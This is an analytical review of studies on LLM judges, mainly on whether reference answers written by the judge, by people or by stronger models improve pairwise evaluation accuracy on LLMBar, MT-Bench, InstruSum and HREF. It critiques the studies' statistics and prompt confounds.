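Five judges are too few to show whether a prompt works in general. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 ways of prompting on 25 open models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-3.1-405B. Its basic prompt already contains Zeng and colleagues' rules, so the comparison isolates what a reference adds to those rules. The tests used both LLMBar sets, along with 200 pairs from MT-Bench and 411 from InstruSum, a dataset of news summaries written to a specific request. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

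| Prompt | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Rules + the judge's own reference | 76.2 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 65.2 |
| Rules + GPT-4o's reference | 76.7 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| Rules + metrics + own reference | 76.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 |

With its own references, the judge gained four points on the Adversarial set and lost about one point on each of MT-Bench and InstruSum, all statistically significant differences. With GPT-4o's references, it gained only half a point more on the Adversarial set. Shi and colleagues' 2026 tests also found a near tie. On MT-Bench and InstruSum, GPT-4o's references made no significant difference.

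The results differ between datasets roughly as the one-to-many problem would lead us to expect. In InstruSum, both candidates summarise the same article, so a judge can't identify the worse one by noticing that it answers a different question. MT-Bench is weaker evidence about adherence because its labels record preference. Still, self-generated references help on pairs built to mislead judges and slightly hurt elsewhere, so they are not an obvious default.

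Liu and colleagues also measured self-agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement between the two orders. Self-agreement fell from 46.0 with the rules alone to 41.1 with the judge's own reference. The largest drop was on InstruSum, from 32.4 to 24.9. On the Adversarial set, where accuracy rose, self-agreement fell from 47.3 to 44.5. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023, when references turned some consistent errors into verdicts that depended on the order. References written by GPT-4o reduced overall self-agreement slightly less, to 42.5.

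Many of the 25 models also have low scores, which the averages don't show. With the rules alone, the smallest models score below 50% on the Adversarial set, and Llama-3.1-405B scores 83.1%. Liu and colleagues found that weaker models tended to gain more from their best prompt, with a rank correlation of −0.455 between starting accuracy and gain. Part of that correlation arises because the gain is the best score minus the starting score, so a model whose starting score was low by chance will look both weaker and more improvable. Strong models also have less room to improve.

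When the 25 models used their own references, the highest score on the Adversarial set was 85.9%. Llama-3.1-405B scored 87.8% with GPT-4o's references, the highest of all 375 combinations of model and prompt. So references still helped the best open judge of 2024 somewhat, at least on pairs designed to mislead judges.

### Arena-Hard, where the judge must answer first

Arena-Hard is an automatic benchmark that ranks chat models by having a judge compare their responses to difficult user requests. Its 2024 prompt requires the judge to first write its own answer as a reference, then compare both responses with it, correct their mistakes, and finally give a verdict.

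Liu and colleagues tested this prompt too. On LLMBar-Adversarial, the 25 open models scored 46.2% with it, compared with 53.5% with the rules-only prompt. GPT-4o as the judge scored 78.8%, compared with 84.5%. On MT-Bench, this prompt beat the rules-only prompt by 1.4 points for the open models and 3.4 points for GPT-4o.

Read quickly, these figures suggest that answering first makes a judge worse at recognising adherence. But the two prompts differ in several other ways:

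- Arena-Hard's prompt leaves out the rules that put adherence first, which were worth 7.7 points to GPT-4 in the LLMBar paper.
- It asks the judge to consider creativity, novelty and any important information that a response leaves out, all of which can favour an elaborate response that misses the point.
- It asks for an explanation before the verdict.
- Liu and colleagues had to replace its five-point scale with a choice between two responses.

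Asking the judge for an explanation is probably not the main cause, because adding that request to the rules-only prompt left the open models' average on the Adversarial set almost unchanged, at 53.6%. The criteria are a more likely cause, because the judge prompts of AlpacaEval and WildBench, another chat benchmark, also scored below the rules-only prompt on this set, and neither asks the judge to answer first. Isolating the effect of the answer-first step would require deleting only that instruction from Arena-Hard's prompt.

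Arena-Hard's references also differ from those discussed so far because the judge writes them with both candidates already in the prompt. This is cheaper because it needs only one call, but it removes the protection against the candidates' mistakes that a separate call provides.

### What the separate call adds

*Do Before You Judge*, which Lin and colleagues published in the Findings of the EMNLP conference in November 2025, provides a better test of the separate call, although they don't present it that way. For exam and maths questions, the baseline prompt already includes an instruction to solve the question step by step before grading. The self-reference prompt repeats that instruction, and the main difference is that it also includes the answer the judge gave earlier, without seeing the candidate's.

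Solving the problem in isolation first still improved grading on MMLU Pro for judges with enough knowledge, so solving it with the candidate answer in view evidently doesn't fully replace solving it beforehand. But Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether the method, which they tested on grading single answers, also works for comparing pairs.

The study's open-ended datasets, which include roleplay and creative writing from MT-Bench, do not fill this gap because they use no sample response as a reference. The judge sees a question, two answers and another model's verdict on which is better, and must decide whether that verdict is right. Its reference is its own earlier verdict on the same two answers.

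These datasets do show that a judge can hold strongly to something it has already decided. On the writing questions, the correlation between whether Llama-3.1-405B's own verdict was right and whether it graded the other model's verdict correctly rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when it could see its earlier verdict. A judge that only checked whether the two verdicts matched would produce a correlation close to 1. A judge that can see its first verdict therefore adds little as an independent second opinion.

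Lin and colleagues conclude from the correlations that anyone using self-generated references can choose a judge by testing how well it answers questions. This is convenient where it applies, but the test requires questions with known answers, and most instructions have none.

### Judges that reason before they answer

All the judges in the LLMBar paper, and almost all in the study by Liu and colleagues, were models that answer directly unless told to reason. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before replying. A judge built on one of these models may draft its own answer without being asked, which would make a separate reference partly redundant.

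Liu and colleagues' 2024 results show an early sign of this. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason in this way, scored 88.6% on LLMBar-Adversarial with the rules-only prompt. GPT-4o scored 84.5% with the same prompt, and no open model scored as high as o1-mini with any kind of reference. However, o1-mini is only one model, and on the Natural set it scored 92.5%, below GPT-4o's 97.5%.

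*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, using three small Qwen 3 models that can each judge with or without a "thinking" stage. It also gives the non-thinking judges a reference, but a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote it, so the results are not direct evidence about self-generated references. The judges were tested on RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs in four categories. The relevant category here is Chat Hard, because most of its pairs come from LLMBar.

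| Accuracy on Chat Hard (%) | No reference | Sonnet's reference | Thinking, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 44.5 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 46.6 | 49.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 60.1 | 70.3 | 78.8 |

For the 4B model, the reference added ten points and thinking added almost nineteen. On RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers maths and code, the same model went from 77.1% to 85.7% with the reference and to 96.1% with thinking. On Chat Hard, the reference raised the judge's computation by about half, while thinking raised it by 87%. But the figure for the reference almost certainly excludes the computation used to write it, since Sonnet wrote it and Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size. A judge that wrote its own reference would need extra computation to do so, which would narrow the difference.

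The smallest model barely improved with either aid and stayed below chance. On ordinary chat, the reference lowered its score from 64.0% to 57.1%. A good reference evidently doesn't help a judge that is too weak to compare responses with it. The 1.7B model also did worse in one category, falling from 71.6% to 67.9% on safety, where the right response is often a refusal.

On this evidence, a small judge that can reason should do so before anyone spends money on references for it. Jayarao and colleagues did not test reasoning and references together, so it is unclear whether a judge that reasons would still benefit from a reference. If its thinking already contains a good draft answer, a second one adds little. But the judge thinks with both candidates in view, so an answer written beforehand might still protect it from their influence. An experiment with four conditions would settle this by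 testing the same judge with and without thinking, each with and without its own earlier answer. Nearly all present-day judges reason, so for them this comparison would be more useful than a gain of another few points on the 2023 prompts.

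## Benchmark tests of references written by people

A person is unlikely to misread an instruction in exactly the way a judge model does, so a human-written reference might correct errors that a self-generated one would repeat. The most detailed test of this idea is still *HREF*, which Lyu and colleagues released in December 2024. Its judges are two GPT-4 models and two Llama 3.1 models, all now old, but it covers a wide range of everyday tasks and reports results for each one separately.

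### Annotators who never saw the reference

The test uses 438 instructions in 11 categories. For eight of these, including brainstorming, summarisation and rewriting, the instructions and answers come mostly from the test set of No Robots, an existing dataset written by people. For the other three, which concern scientific texts, hired experts wrote both. For each instruction, Lyu and colleagues took responses from four models out of a pool of 32 and paired each with one from Llama-3.1-405B, which gave 1,752 pairs. Two of the four responses were longer than the 405B model's and two were shorter, so a judge could not do well just by favouring length.

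Four people from a group of 16 who had passed a screening test judged each pair. They spent about three minutes on each judgement and could call a tie. They saw the instruction and the two responses but not the human-written answer. Seeing it might have led them to favor whichever response resembled it, and a judge with the same reference would then have agreed with them for the wrong reason. But without the reference, annotators may miss a mistake it would have exposed, in which case a judge that uses it correctly is marked wrong.

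### What 67% agreement means

Lyu and colleagues score a judge by leave-one-out agreement. They set aside one of the four human votes on a pair, take the most common choice among the other three, and check whether the judge made the same choice. They repeat this for each of the four votes and average the results. To score the annotators, they compare each set-aside vote with the most common choice among the rest.

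| Votes on a pair | Score of a judge that sides with the majority | Average score of the four annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2–2 | 0.5, whichever side it picks | 0 |

The last row has a zero because removing a vote for A leaves one vote for A and two for B, so the removed vote never matches the majority of the remaining votes.

The annotators scored 67.0% overall, which is roughly what one more person from the same pool would be expected to score, and it isn't a ceiling. Ignoring ties, let u, m and s be the shares of 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2 pairs. Then u + 0.75m = 0.67, so s can be anything from 0.11 to 0.33. A judge that always sided with the majority would score 1 − s/2, which is between 84% and 95%. Llama-3.1-70B reached 67.9% with references, so it matched the consensus slightly better than a typical annotator does. That is a weaker achievement than the paper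 suggests when it describes the model as outperforming humans.

The disagreement shrinks any measured improvement from a reference. No reference can change a judge's score on a 2–2 pair, and on a 3–1 pair, four other people might have voted the other way.

### Three judges gained and one lost

| Judge | No reference (%) | Human-written reference (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.2 | 67.9 | +1.7 |
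| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.8 | 66.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 59.4 | 62.6 | +3.2 |
| Small Llama 3.1 | 58.7 | 56.8 | −1.9 |

Lyu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a certain level of ability before it can use a reference. That would fit the result for the small Qwen judge, which barely gained from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's references.

A gain of 1.7 points is only about 30 pairs out of 1,752. If the reference changed the verdict on 15% of pairs, chance would typically change the number judged correctly by about 16, and by more in practice because each reference is used for four pairs. GPT-4's gain looks real, but I would not put much weight on any one of the other three changes.

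The two conditions also differ in more than the reference. The version with a reference tells the judge to compare each response with the human one when it checks whether the response follows the instruction, sounds natural and gets its facts right. As printed, the two prompts also contain different worked examples. In a separate test of Llama-3.1-70B with references, swapping the examples for another set lowered agreement from 68.4% to 66.2%, a bigger change than the reference itself produced. (The paper prints identical text for two prompts whose examples are supposed to differ, so the mismatch may be a printing error.)

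Both prompts list five questions for the judge to consider, which may have left less for the reference to add. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges score single responses from 1 to 5 and removed the scoring criteria, the reference or both. A reference raised the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores from 0.638 to 0.666 when the prompt included the criteria, and from 0.487 to 0.591 when it did not. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gains were 0.060 with the criteria and 0.209 without. A reference evidently gives a judge some of the same guidance as a rubric, though this experiment did not compare human-written references with other kinds.

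### Which tasks gained

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The last column of the table shows how often the annotators chose the response closer to the human answer, as measured by RoBERTa-Large, a small model that turns texts into vectors. This is close to a direct measurement of g, the share of pairs in which the reference points to the right response.

| Task | Llama-70B alone (%) | With reference (%) | Change | GPT-4's change | GPT-4-Turbo's change | Similarity alone (%) |
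|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed question answering | 64.8 | 73.0 | +8.2 | +8.3 | +4.2 | 68.8 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8 | 73.8 | +7.0 | +3.3 | +0.7 | 70.0 |
| Generation | 64.1 | 70.3 | +6.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 64.1 |
| Extraction | 69.7 | 75.6 | +5.9 | +1.5 | +3.1 | 69.9 |
| Multi-document synthesis | 63.5 | 66.0 | +2.5 | +4.8 | −2.0 | 55.5 |
| Classification | 66.0 | 68.1 | +2.1 | +5.4 | +5.6 | 61.9 |
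| Rewriting | 73.4 | 75.4 | +2.0 | +1.5 | 0.0 | 64.8 |
| Summarisation | 68.0 | 66.9 | −1.1 | +5.7 | +2.5 | 61.0 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | −2.8 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
| Open question answering | 58.5 | 55.3 | −3.2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | 60.5 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | −5.0 | +3.5 | +2.8 | 71.5 |

All three larger judges improved with human-written references on closed question answering, extraction, classification and reasoning over numbers. In these tasks the answer is usually in the supplied text or is one of a few options, so a judge can use the reference to tell which response is right. A reference is much less useful for brainstorming. For one instruction, about what to look for when buying a car, a person's list of tips is little help in judging which of two other lists is better. Choosing by similarity to the reference did about as well as guessing on brainstorming, and Llama-70B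 got worse, as the simple formula predicts.

Open question answering and fact checking don't fit this explanation. On both, similarity to the reference predicted the annotators' choices better than Llama-70B did without a reference, so the references favoured the right response often enough to help. Both GPT-4 judges improved, and the small Llama gained 4.7 points on fact checking. Llama-70B's losses therefore seem to come from how it used the references. Perhaps it penalised correct facts that the human answer left out. The fact-checking loss may also be noise. The judges' scores on that task all fall on quarter points, which implies 100 pairs, so a five-point loss is five pairs.

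Closed question answering departs from the formula in the other direction. Llama-70B scored 73.0% with the reference and 64.8% without it, while similarity scored 68.8%. A mixture of the judge's unaided score and similarity would fall between 64.8% and 68.8%, so the human answer must have helped the judge read the task, probably by reducing the need to search the passage. Length may have contributed too. Always choosing the shorter response scored 65.6% on this task, better than the unaided judge, and across all tasks the references cut Llama-70B's excess preference for longer responses to 1.4 percentage points.

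Newer judges show a similar divide. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens. The references included expert-written reports, short answers and other evidence. A reference raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7% when the judges checked the final answer of a long chain of reasoning. This gain is unsurprising because the labels record whether the response matches the reference answer. On research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews, the average rose only from 52.2% to 54.1%. Within that group, accuracy rose about eight points on one set of research reports but fell about four points on judgements of the surveys' content.

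Current judges make few mistakes when they have a verified answer to an exam question. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges on 600 questions. On average, the models classified 96.5% of responses correctly. That figure is inflated because the judges' own majority votes set 553 of the 600 labels. Every judge had the verified answer, so the study doesn't measure how much the answer helped.

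### Human-written against model-written references

Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with references from GPT-4-Turbo. All four judges agreed with the annotators more when they had the human-written references, even GPT-4-Turbo, which had its own answers as the alternative. Model-written references can still be useful. When Shi and colleagues put GPT-4o's references into HREF's prompt, their eleven judges averaged 74.8%, compared with 72.3% for a prompt without references.

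The result reversed for RoBERTa and ROUGE, the two methods that only measure similarity. They agreed with the annotators more when the reference came from GPT-4-Turbo. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to style. They think these simple methods are biased because model responses resemble each other more than they resemble human writing. But the methods agreed with people more, so the shared style may have helped. If the reference and both candidates share a style, the remaining differences are more likely to be in content. A language model can partly discount differences in style, so it can use a human answer that a word-counting method handles badly.

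### Trusting a text the judge would rank lower

Three of the four judges benefited from the references, even though all four preferred model responses to the human answers in direct comparison.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a reference can show which candidate is better without being better than either. For example, a one-line answer with the right figure may read worse than two polished paragraphs but still reveal which one has the figure wrong. A reference the judge rates poorly may even be especially useful, because it can add something the judge's verdicts were missing.

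A judge's low ranking is also weak evidence that a human text is bad. *HREF*'s annotators never compared the human answers with the model responses, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed with the judges. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's ratings of human-written stories had a rank correlation above 0.30 with people's ratings on only one of 11 qualities. Judges don't all prefer model writing, though. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), GPT-4o tended to score model-written texts above human ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings stayed close to human annotators' ratings for both kinds of text.

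A judge may discount a reference it finds weak. Researchers could test this with little effort by splitting the pairs in *HREF*'s data according to whether the judge ranked the human answer below both candidates, then comparing the effect of the reference in the two groups.

### Using the reference only where it helped

Since references helped on some tasks and hurt on others, Lyu and colleagues built a composite that uses the best method for each. With Llama-70B as the judge, it uses the human-written reference in seven categories and no reference in brainstorming and summarisation. For open question answering and fact checking, it uses no judge and picks the response closer to the human answer, as measured by RoBERTa. The composite agreed with the annotators 69.4% of the time, 1.5 percentage points more than Llama-70B with references in every category.

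They chose the methods and measured the result on the same 1,752 pairs, and picking the higher of two scores favours whichever method benefited from chance. Suppose two equally good methods give different verdicts on 32 of the roughly 160 pairs in an average category. The gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of √32, or 5.7 pairs, which is 3.5 points. Switching from one method to the other whenever the other scores higher would add about 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 points on average. Chance could therefore account for nearly all of the composite's advantage. Choosing the methods on half of the instructions and scoring them on the other half would have avoided the problem.

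*HREF* ranks models on the larger set of 4,258 instructions, which has no human preference labels that could reveal a bad choice, but the results for open question answering suggest there was one. On that task gpt4all-13b-snoozy, an early and weak chat model, beats Llama-3.1-405B 90.2% of the time, although its overall win rate is 9.9%. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B wins 95.1% of the time after training on sample answers alone. Further training on preferences lowers this to 56.9%, even though it nearly doubles the model's overall win rate. Presumably models trained only on sample answers reply briefly, as people do, and the similarity measure scores them higher for it.

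Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on creative writing in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Judges compared model-written stories with *New Yorker* stories on the same plots, so the human story was a competing entry more than a reference. Claude 3.5's accuracy at ranking the models' stories rose from 64% to 75%, or from 23 to 27 of 36 pairs. The researchers chose the pass mark on the same 12 plots. The correlation with expert rankings was 0.49 at that mark but between 0.20 and 0.37 at the three others they tried. When Claude analysed each story before rating it, with no human story to compare, the correlation was 0.45.

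### Preference more than adherence

*HREF*'s labels record general preference. Under its guidelines, annotators made a single choice after considering whether a response followed the instruction precisely, whether it was helpful, natural and accurate, and which response they liked better. The guidelines also described AI responses as often verbose or repetitive. A human-written reference gives the judge an example of plainer writing, so it could raise agreement with these annotators without improving the judge's understanding of the task.

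Llama-70B's gain on generation may reflect a change in the judge's preferences rather than better judgment of adherence. A human-written poem about tacos does little to show whether another poem follows the instruction to write one, but it can change which poems the judge prefers. The gains on extraction more plausibly reflect adherence. One extraction instruction asks for a numbered list of tick sizes, and a human answer shows the required content and format.

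The labels in LLMBar-Adversarial do record adherence, but the references used there were GPT-4o's, and people only corrected some of them. A direct test would have new annotators answer only the first question about *HREF*'s pairs, whether each response precisely follows the instruction, and then score the existing verdicts against those labels. If the gain from human-written references remained on generation and rewriting, style could not fully explain it.

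## Tests that keep the reference fixed and change the judge's instructions

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, swapping the worked examples in the prompt changed Llama-70B's score more than adding a human-written reference did. The text around a reference may therefore matter as much as the reference. Shi and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by giving the same judges the same GPT-4o references under several prompts. They concluded that references bring only modest gains unless the prompt explains how to use them. Their results partly support that conclusion, but much of the improvement they report would have happened without any reference.

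### Four prompts for the same references

The judges were 11 open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They compared 1,385 pairs: both LLMBar sets, 200 pairs from MT-Bench, 411 from InstruSum and 355 from HREF. Only the LLMBar labels measure adherence alone. The HREF pairs come from five of its 11 categories, and in all five the human-written references had helped Llama-70B. Shi and colleagues left out brainstorming, open question answering and summarisation, where the references had hurt it. They excluded the first two because they are subjective and the third because it overlaps with InstruSum, but the choice probably makes references look slightly more helpful than they are.

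Two of the prompts come from earlier work. LLMBar-Ref, from Zeng and colleagues, lists their rules and then includes the reference without directions for using it. HREF-Ref, from Lyu and colleagues, has the judge compare each response with the reference when checking adherence, naturalness and facts.

The other two, RefEval and RefMatch, are new. RefEval describes the reference as "effective and factually correct" and as an example of successful instruction-following. The judge should check facts against it, consider how closely each response matches it, and mark down content that goes beyond it. With RefMatch, the judge instead picks the response more similar to the reference, although the instruction still determines which similarities count.

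The table gives average accuracy in percent over the eleven judges. Ref-Free is Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference.

| Prompt | Reference? | LLMBar-Adversarial | LLMBar-Natural | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Base | No | 61.7 | 83.1 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| LLMBar-Ref | Yes | 66.3 | 85.5 | 74.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| HREF-Base | No | 54.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
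| HREF-Ref | Yes | 62.3 | 85.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Ref-Free | No | 67.8 | 83.4 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| RefEval | Yes | 74.9 | 86.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 79.1 |
| RefMatch | Yes | 74.1 | 84.6 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 77.7 |

### Half the gain without a reference

Shi and colleagues report that RefEval beats the reference-free baseline, LLMBar-Base, by 6.8 points on average. LLMBar-Base differs from RefEval in wording as well as in having no reference. The gain over Ref-Free is 5.4 points.

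The difference matters more on LLMBar-Adversarial. RefEval scores 13.2 points higher than LLMBar-Base there, and 6.1 of those points come from rewording the prompt without adding a reference. Ref-Free, which has no reference, scores higher than both of the older prompts that have one. Its rule that responses should be brief, with no unrequested explanation, suits a dataset in which the right response is often the shorter one.

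The same wording seems to hurt on MT-Bench, where Ref-Free scores 3.7 points below LLMBar-Base, perhaps because the experts who labelled those pairs liked some explanation. RefEval keeps the brevity rule but scores 76.7%. Its reference shows the judge how long a sensible answer is, which may stop it from applying the rule too strictly. If so, much of RefEval's 5.8-point gain over Ref-Free comes from offsetting the harm done by the rule. HREF-Base reaches 76.5% on the same pairs without a reference.

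The remaining 7.1 points on LLMBar-Adversarial, from 67.8% to 74.9%, are not purely the reference's work either. RefEval also adds the rule against content that goes beyond the reference, along with the directions for comparing. The older prompts allow a similar comparison. Adding a reference to Lyu and colleagues' prompt raises its Adversarial score by 8.3 points, more than RefEval gains over Ref-Free, though from a starting point near chance. Adding one to Zeng and colleagues' prompt gains 4.6. (The paper doesn't print LLMBar-Base, so some of the 4.6 could be due to Zeng and colleagues' rules. It probably contains them, since its version for scoring single responses does.)

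References helped on this set under all three families of prompt, including the ones with little guidance. On the other four datasets, RefEval gained more from a reference than the older prompts did (3.4 to 7.3 points, compared with −0.1 to 2.4).

In another test, the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5. With a reference, results rose from 67.8% to 73.6% for the eleven judges and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together. The prompt without a reference uses Zeng and colleagues' rules, while the prompt with one uses RefEval's, so the effect of the reference can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

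### Which instructions matter

The paper's appendix includes several more judge prompts that help show which of RefEval's instructions matter. Each prompt below includes at least one reference from a stronger model.

| Prompt | How the judge should use the reference | Rule about extra content | LLMBar-Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HREF-Ref | Compare on adherence, naturalness and facts | Unrelated information breaks the instruction | 62.3 |
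| LLMBar-Ref | No directions | No more than the instruction asks for | 66.3 |
| RefEval-Rules | See whether a response is similarly effective | No more than the instruction asks for | 67.2 |
| Multi-Ref Avg | Pick the response closer to three references overall | None | 67.4 |
| Multi-Ref Max | Pick the response with the best match to any of three references | None | 68.1 |
| RefMatch-Rules-CoT | Reason briefly, then pick the closer response | Extra information means no match | 73.3 |
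| RefMatch | Pick the closer response | Extra information means no match | 74.1 |
| RefEval | Treat it as a model of success and compare closeness | Nothing beyond the reference, no unrequested explanation | 74.9 |

The most telling test is RefEval-Rules, which uses Zeng and colleagues' rules, labels the reference as the ground truth and instructs the judge to use it "to understand what a successful answer looks like". The paper recommends this kind of explicit guidance, but RefEval-Rules scores less than a point above LLMBar-Ref.

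The three prompts that score above 73% all tell the judge to compare how close the responses are to the reference and to count extra content against a match. The two multi-reference prompts include the closeness comparison without the rule against extra content, and score about six points lower than RefMatch. RefEval-Rules has a rule against extra content but no closeness comparison, and scores about as badly. The combination seems to matter, perhaps because "closer to the reference" is too vague unless the judge is also told that a long response containing the right answer plus three other things is not a close match.

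These prompts differ in several ways, so comparing them can only suggest an explanation. The multi-reference prompts, for instance, might do badly because three references are confusing. Brief reasoning is a less likely cause, since RefMatch-Rules-CoT also has it. Deleting RefEval's rules one at a time, with the reference unchanged, would test the explanation properly.

Length also remains a possible explanation. Penalising whatever goes beyond the reference tests adherence well if the reference is complete and concise, but it rewards brevity if the reference is merely short. The paper doesn't print the prompt GPT-4o answered when it wrote the references, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o had to be concise.

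### Who wrote the reference

Under Zeng and colleagues' prompt, the eleven judges did about as well on LLMBar-Adversarial with their own references as with GPT-4o's. On the other four datasets, GPT-4o's references were ahead by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

Switching to a better reference writer, GPT-4o, did not help the smallest judges. The six judges with 9 billion parameters or fewer scored 62.1% on the Adversarial set with their own references and 61.1% with GPT-4o's. The two largest judges, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, improved slightly, from 77.5% to 78.6%.

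However, references had little effect under Zeng and colleagues' prompt, and if a judge makes little use of its reference, a better one can't help much. The same comparison under RefEval would be more informative, but Shi and colleagues did not run the open judges with self-generated references under that prompt.

A smaller test varied the source of the references. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B judged with RefEval, using references from GPT-4o or two much weaker models. The figures are averages over four datasets, excluding HREF.

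| Reference written by | Llama-3.1-70B (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.0 | 72.6 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4 | 73.1 |
| Nobody (Ref-Free prompt) | 83.2 | 71.0 |

The paper's text compares Llama's scores of 85.0% with Nemo's references and 83.4% with the weakest references to a reference-free score of 80.3%, the figure given earlier for this judge. This appears to be a mistake, because 80.3% is Llama's score on LLMBar-Adversarial alone. The matching average is the 83.2% in the table, so the gain is 1.8 points with Nemo's references, not 4.7, and 0.2 points with the weakest, not 3.1.

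That removes most of the evidence that a mediocre reference is good enough for a strong judge. Such a reference still seems good enough for the weak judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, which gained about two points from Tulu's references, nearly as much as from GPT-4o's. This fits the simple formula, in which worse references can still help a less accurate judge.

### What stronger judges gain

Stronger judges benefit less from a reference. The six smallest judges gained an average of 6.6 points across the five datasets when switched from Ref-Free to RefEval, the two largest gained 1.7, and GPT-4o, judging with its own references, gained 0.8.

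For the two largest open judges, PRePair scored highest on LLMBar-Adversarial, averaging 82.7%, slightly above RefEval's 81.3%. PRePair needs no reference, only extra calls to the same judge, which writes down the faults of each response separately and then compares them. It does less well on ordinary pairs. On HREF, these judges averaged 80.7% with PRePair and 87.8% with RefEval.

GPT-4o's results also show when matching responses to a reference lowers accuracy. Its average fell from 86.8% with Ref-Free to 84.6% with RefMatch, and its score on LLMBar-Adversarial fell from 85.4% to 84.2%. RefMatch makes a judge rely on the reference as much as a prompt can, so the judge's score is roughly the share of pairs in which the right response looks closer to the reference. Matching helped the open judges because that share was 74.1%, well above their 67.8% accuracy without a reference. It hurt GPT-4o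 because GPT-4o was already right more often than a comparison with its reference would be.

GPT-4o's 84.2% is also ten points higher than the open judges' score under the same prompt, and GPT-4o wrote the references in both cases. How often a reference leads a judge to the right verdict evidently depends partly on how well the judge can tell which similarities matter. A weak judge may see "6s²" in both a reference and a response and miss that one of them never gives the number.

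The paper's table does not support its claim that RefEval brought a statistically significant improvement over the reference-free prompts for every model. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.3 points over Ref-Free, and the table does not mark the gain as significant. Qwen-2.5-14B did worse with RefEval, at 82.4% compared with 83.3%, yet the table marks the higher, reference-free score as significantly worse, which must be an error.

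The overall averages also don't match. Averaging the eleven judges in that table gives 75.8% for Ref-Free and 80.0% for RefEval, while the table of results by dataset has 73.7% and 79.1%. A reference adds 4.2 points by the first pair of figures and 5.4 by the second. Both pairs show a gain, but its exact size is uncertain by about a point.

References also made the judges agree with each other more. Any two of the eleven gave the same verdict on 76.6% of pairs with Ref-Free and 81.4% with RefEval. Shi and colleagues attribute this to "shared grounding", but greater accuracy would produce a rise of about this size by itself. Two judges with accuracy p and independent errors agree on this share of pairs:

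p² + (1 − p)²

If two judges choosing between two options made errors independently, they would agree 61% of the time at 73.7% accuracy and 67% at 79.1%. Real judges make many of the same errors, so they agree more often than this at both levels, but their agreement rose by slightly less than the predicted six points. The agreement figures therefore add little to the accuracy figures.

### Twenty-three rewritten references

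GPT-4o gains little from its own references, but better ones might still help it. Shi and colleagues tested this on LLMBar-Adversarial with what they call human "Oracle" references. They randomly selected 23 of the pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged using its own references. A team member then revised the references for those pairs, seeing the instructions but not the candidate responses or the labels. They left GPT-4o's other 296 references unchanged.

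| Judge | Ref-Free (%) | RefEval, original references (%) | RefEval, 23 revised (%) | RefMatch, original references (%) | RefMatch, 23 revised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 71.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 79.9 | 83.9 |

All eight scores rose. Keeping the reviser from seeing the responses was a good precaution, because someone who knew the right answer could easily have written a reference that resembled it.

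The choice of pairs is a problem, though, because GPT-4o had misjudged all 23 and its score on them could hardly fall. Any rewriting that changed a few verdicts, even a neutral paraphrase, would have tended to raise it. The test needed a control in which GPT-4o wrote fresh references for the same 23 instructions. The other three judges' results are better evidence, since nobody chose the pairs based on those judges' errors. But those judges had been using the same flawed references, and they are likely to misjudge pairs that GPT-4o misjudges.

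GPT-4o's gain of 1.6 points is about 10 verdicts out of 638. It had made between 23 and 46 wrong verdicts on the 23 pairs, depending on how many pairs it misjudged in both orders, so the revised references corrected between about a fifth and just under half of those errors. GPT-4o still made the remaining errors when given an expert-written reference. Either it could not use the reference, or the labels on some of those pairs are debatable.

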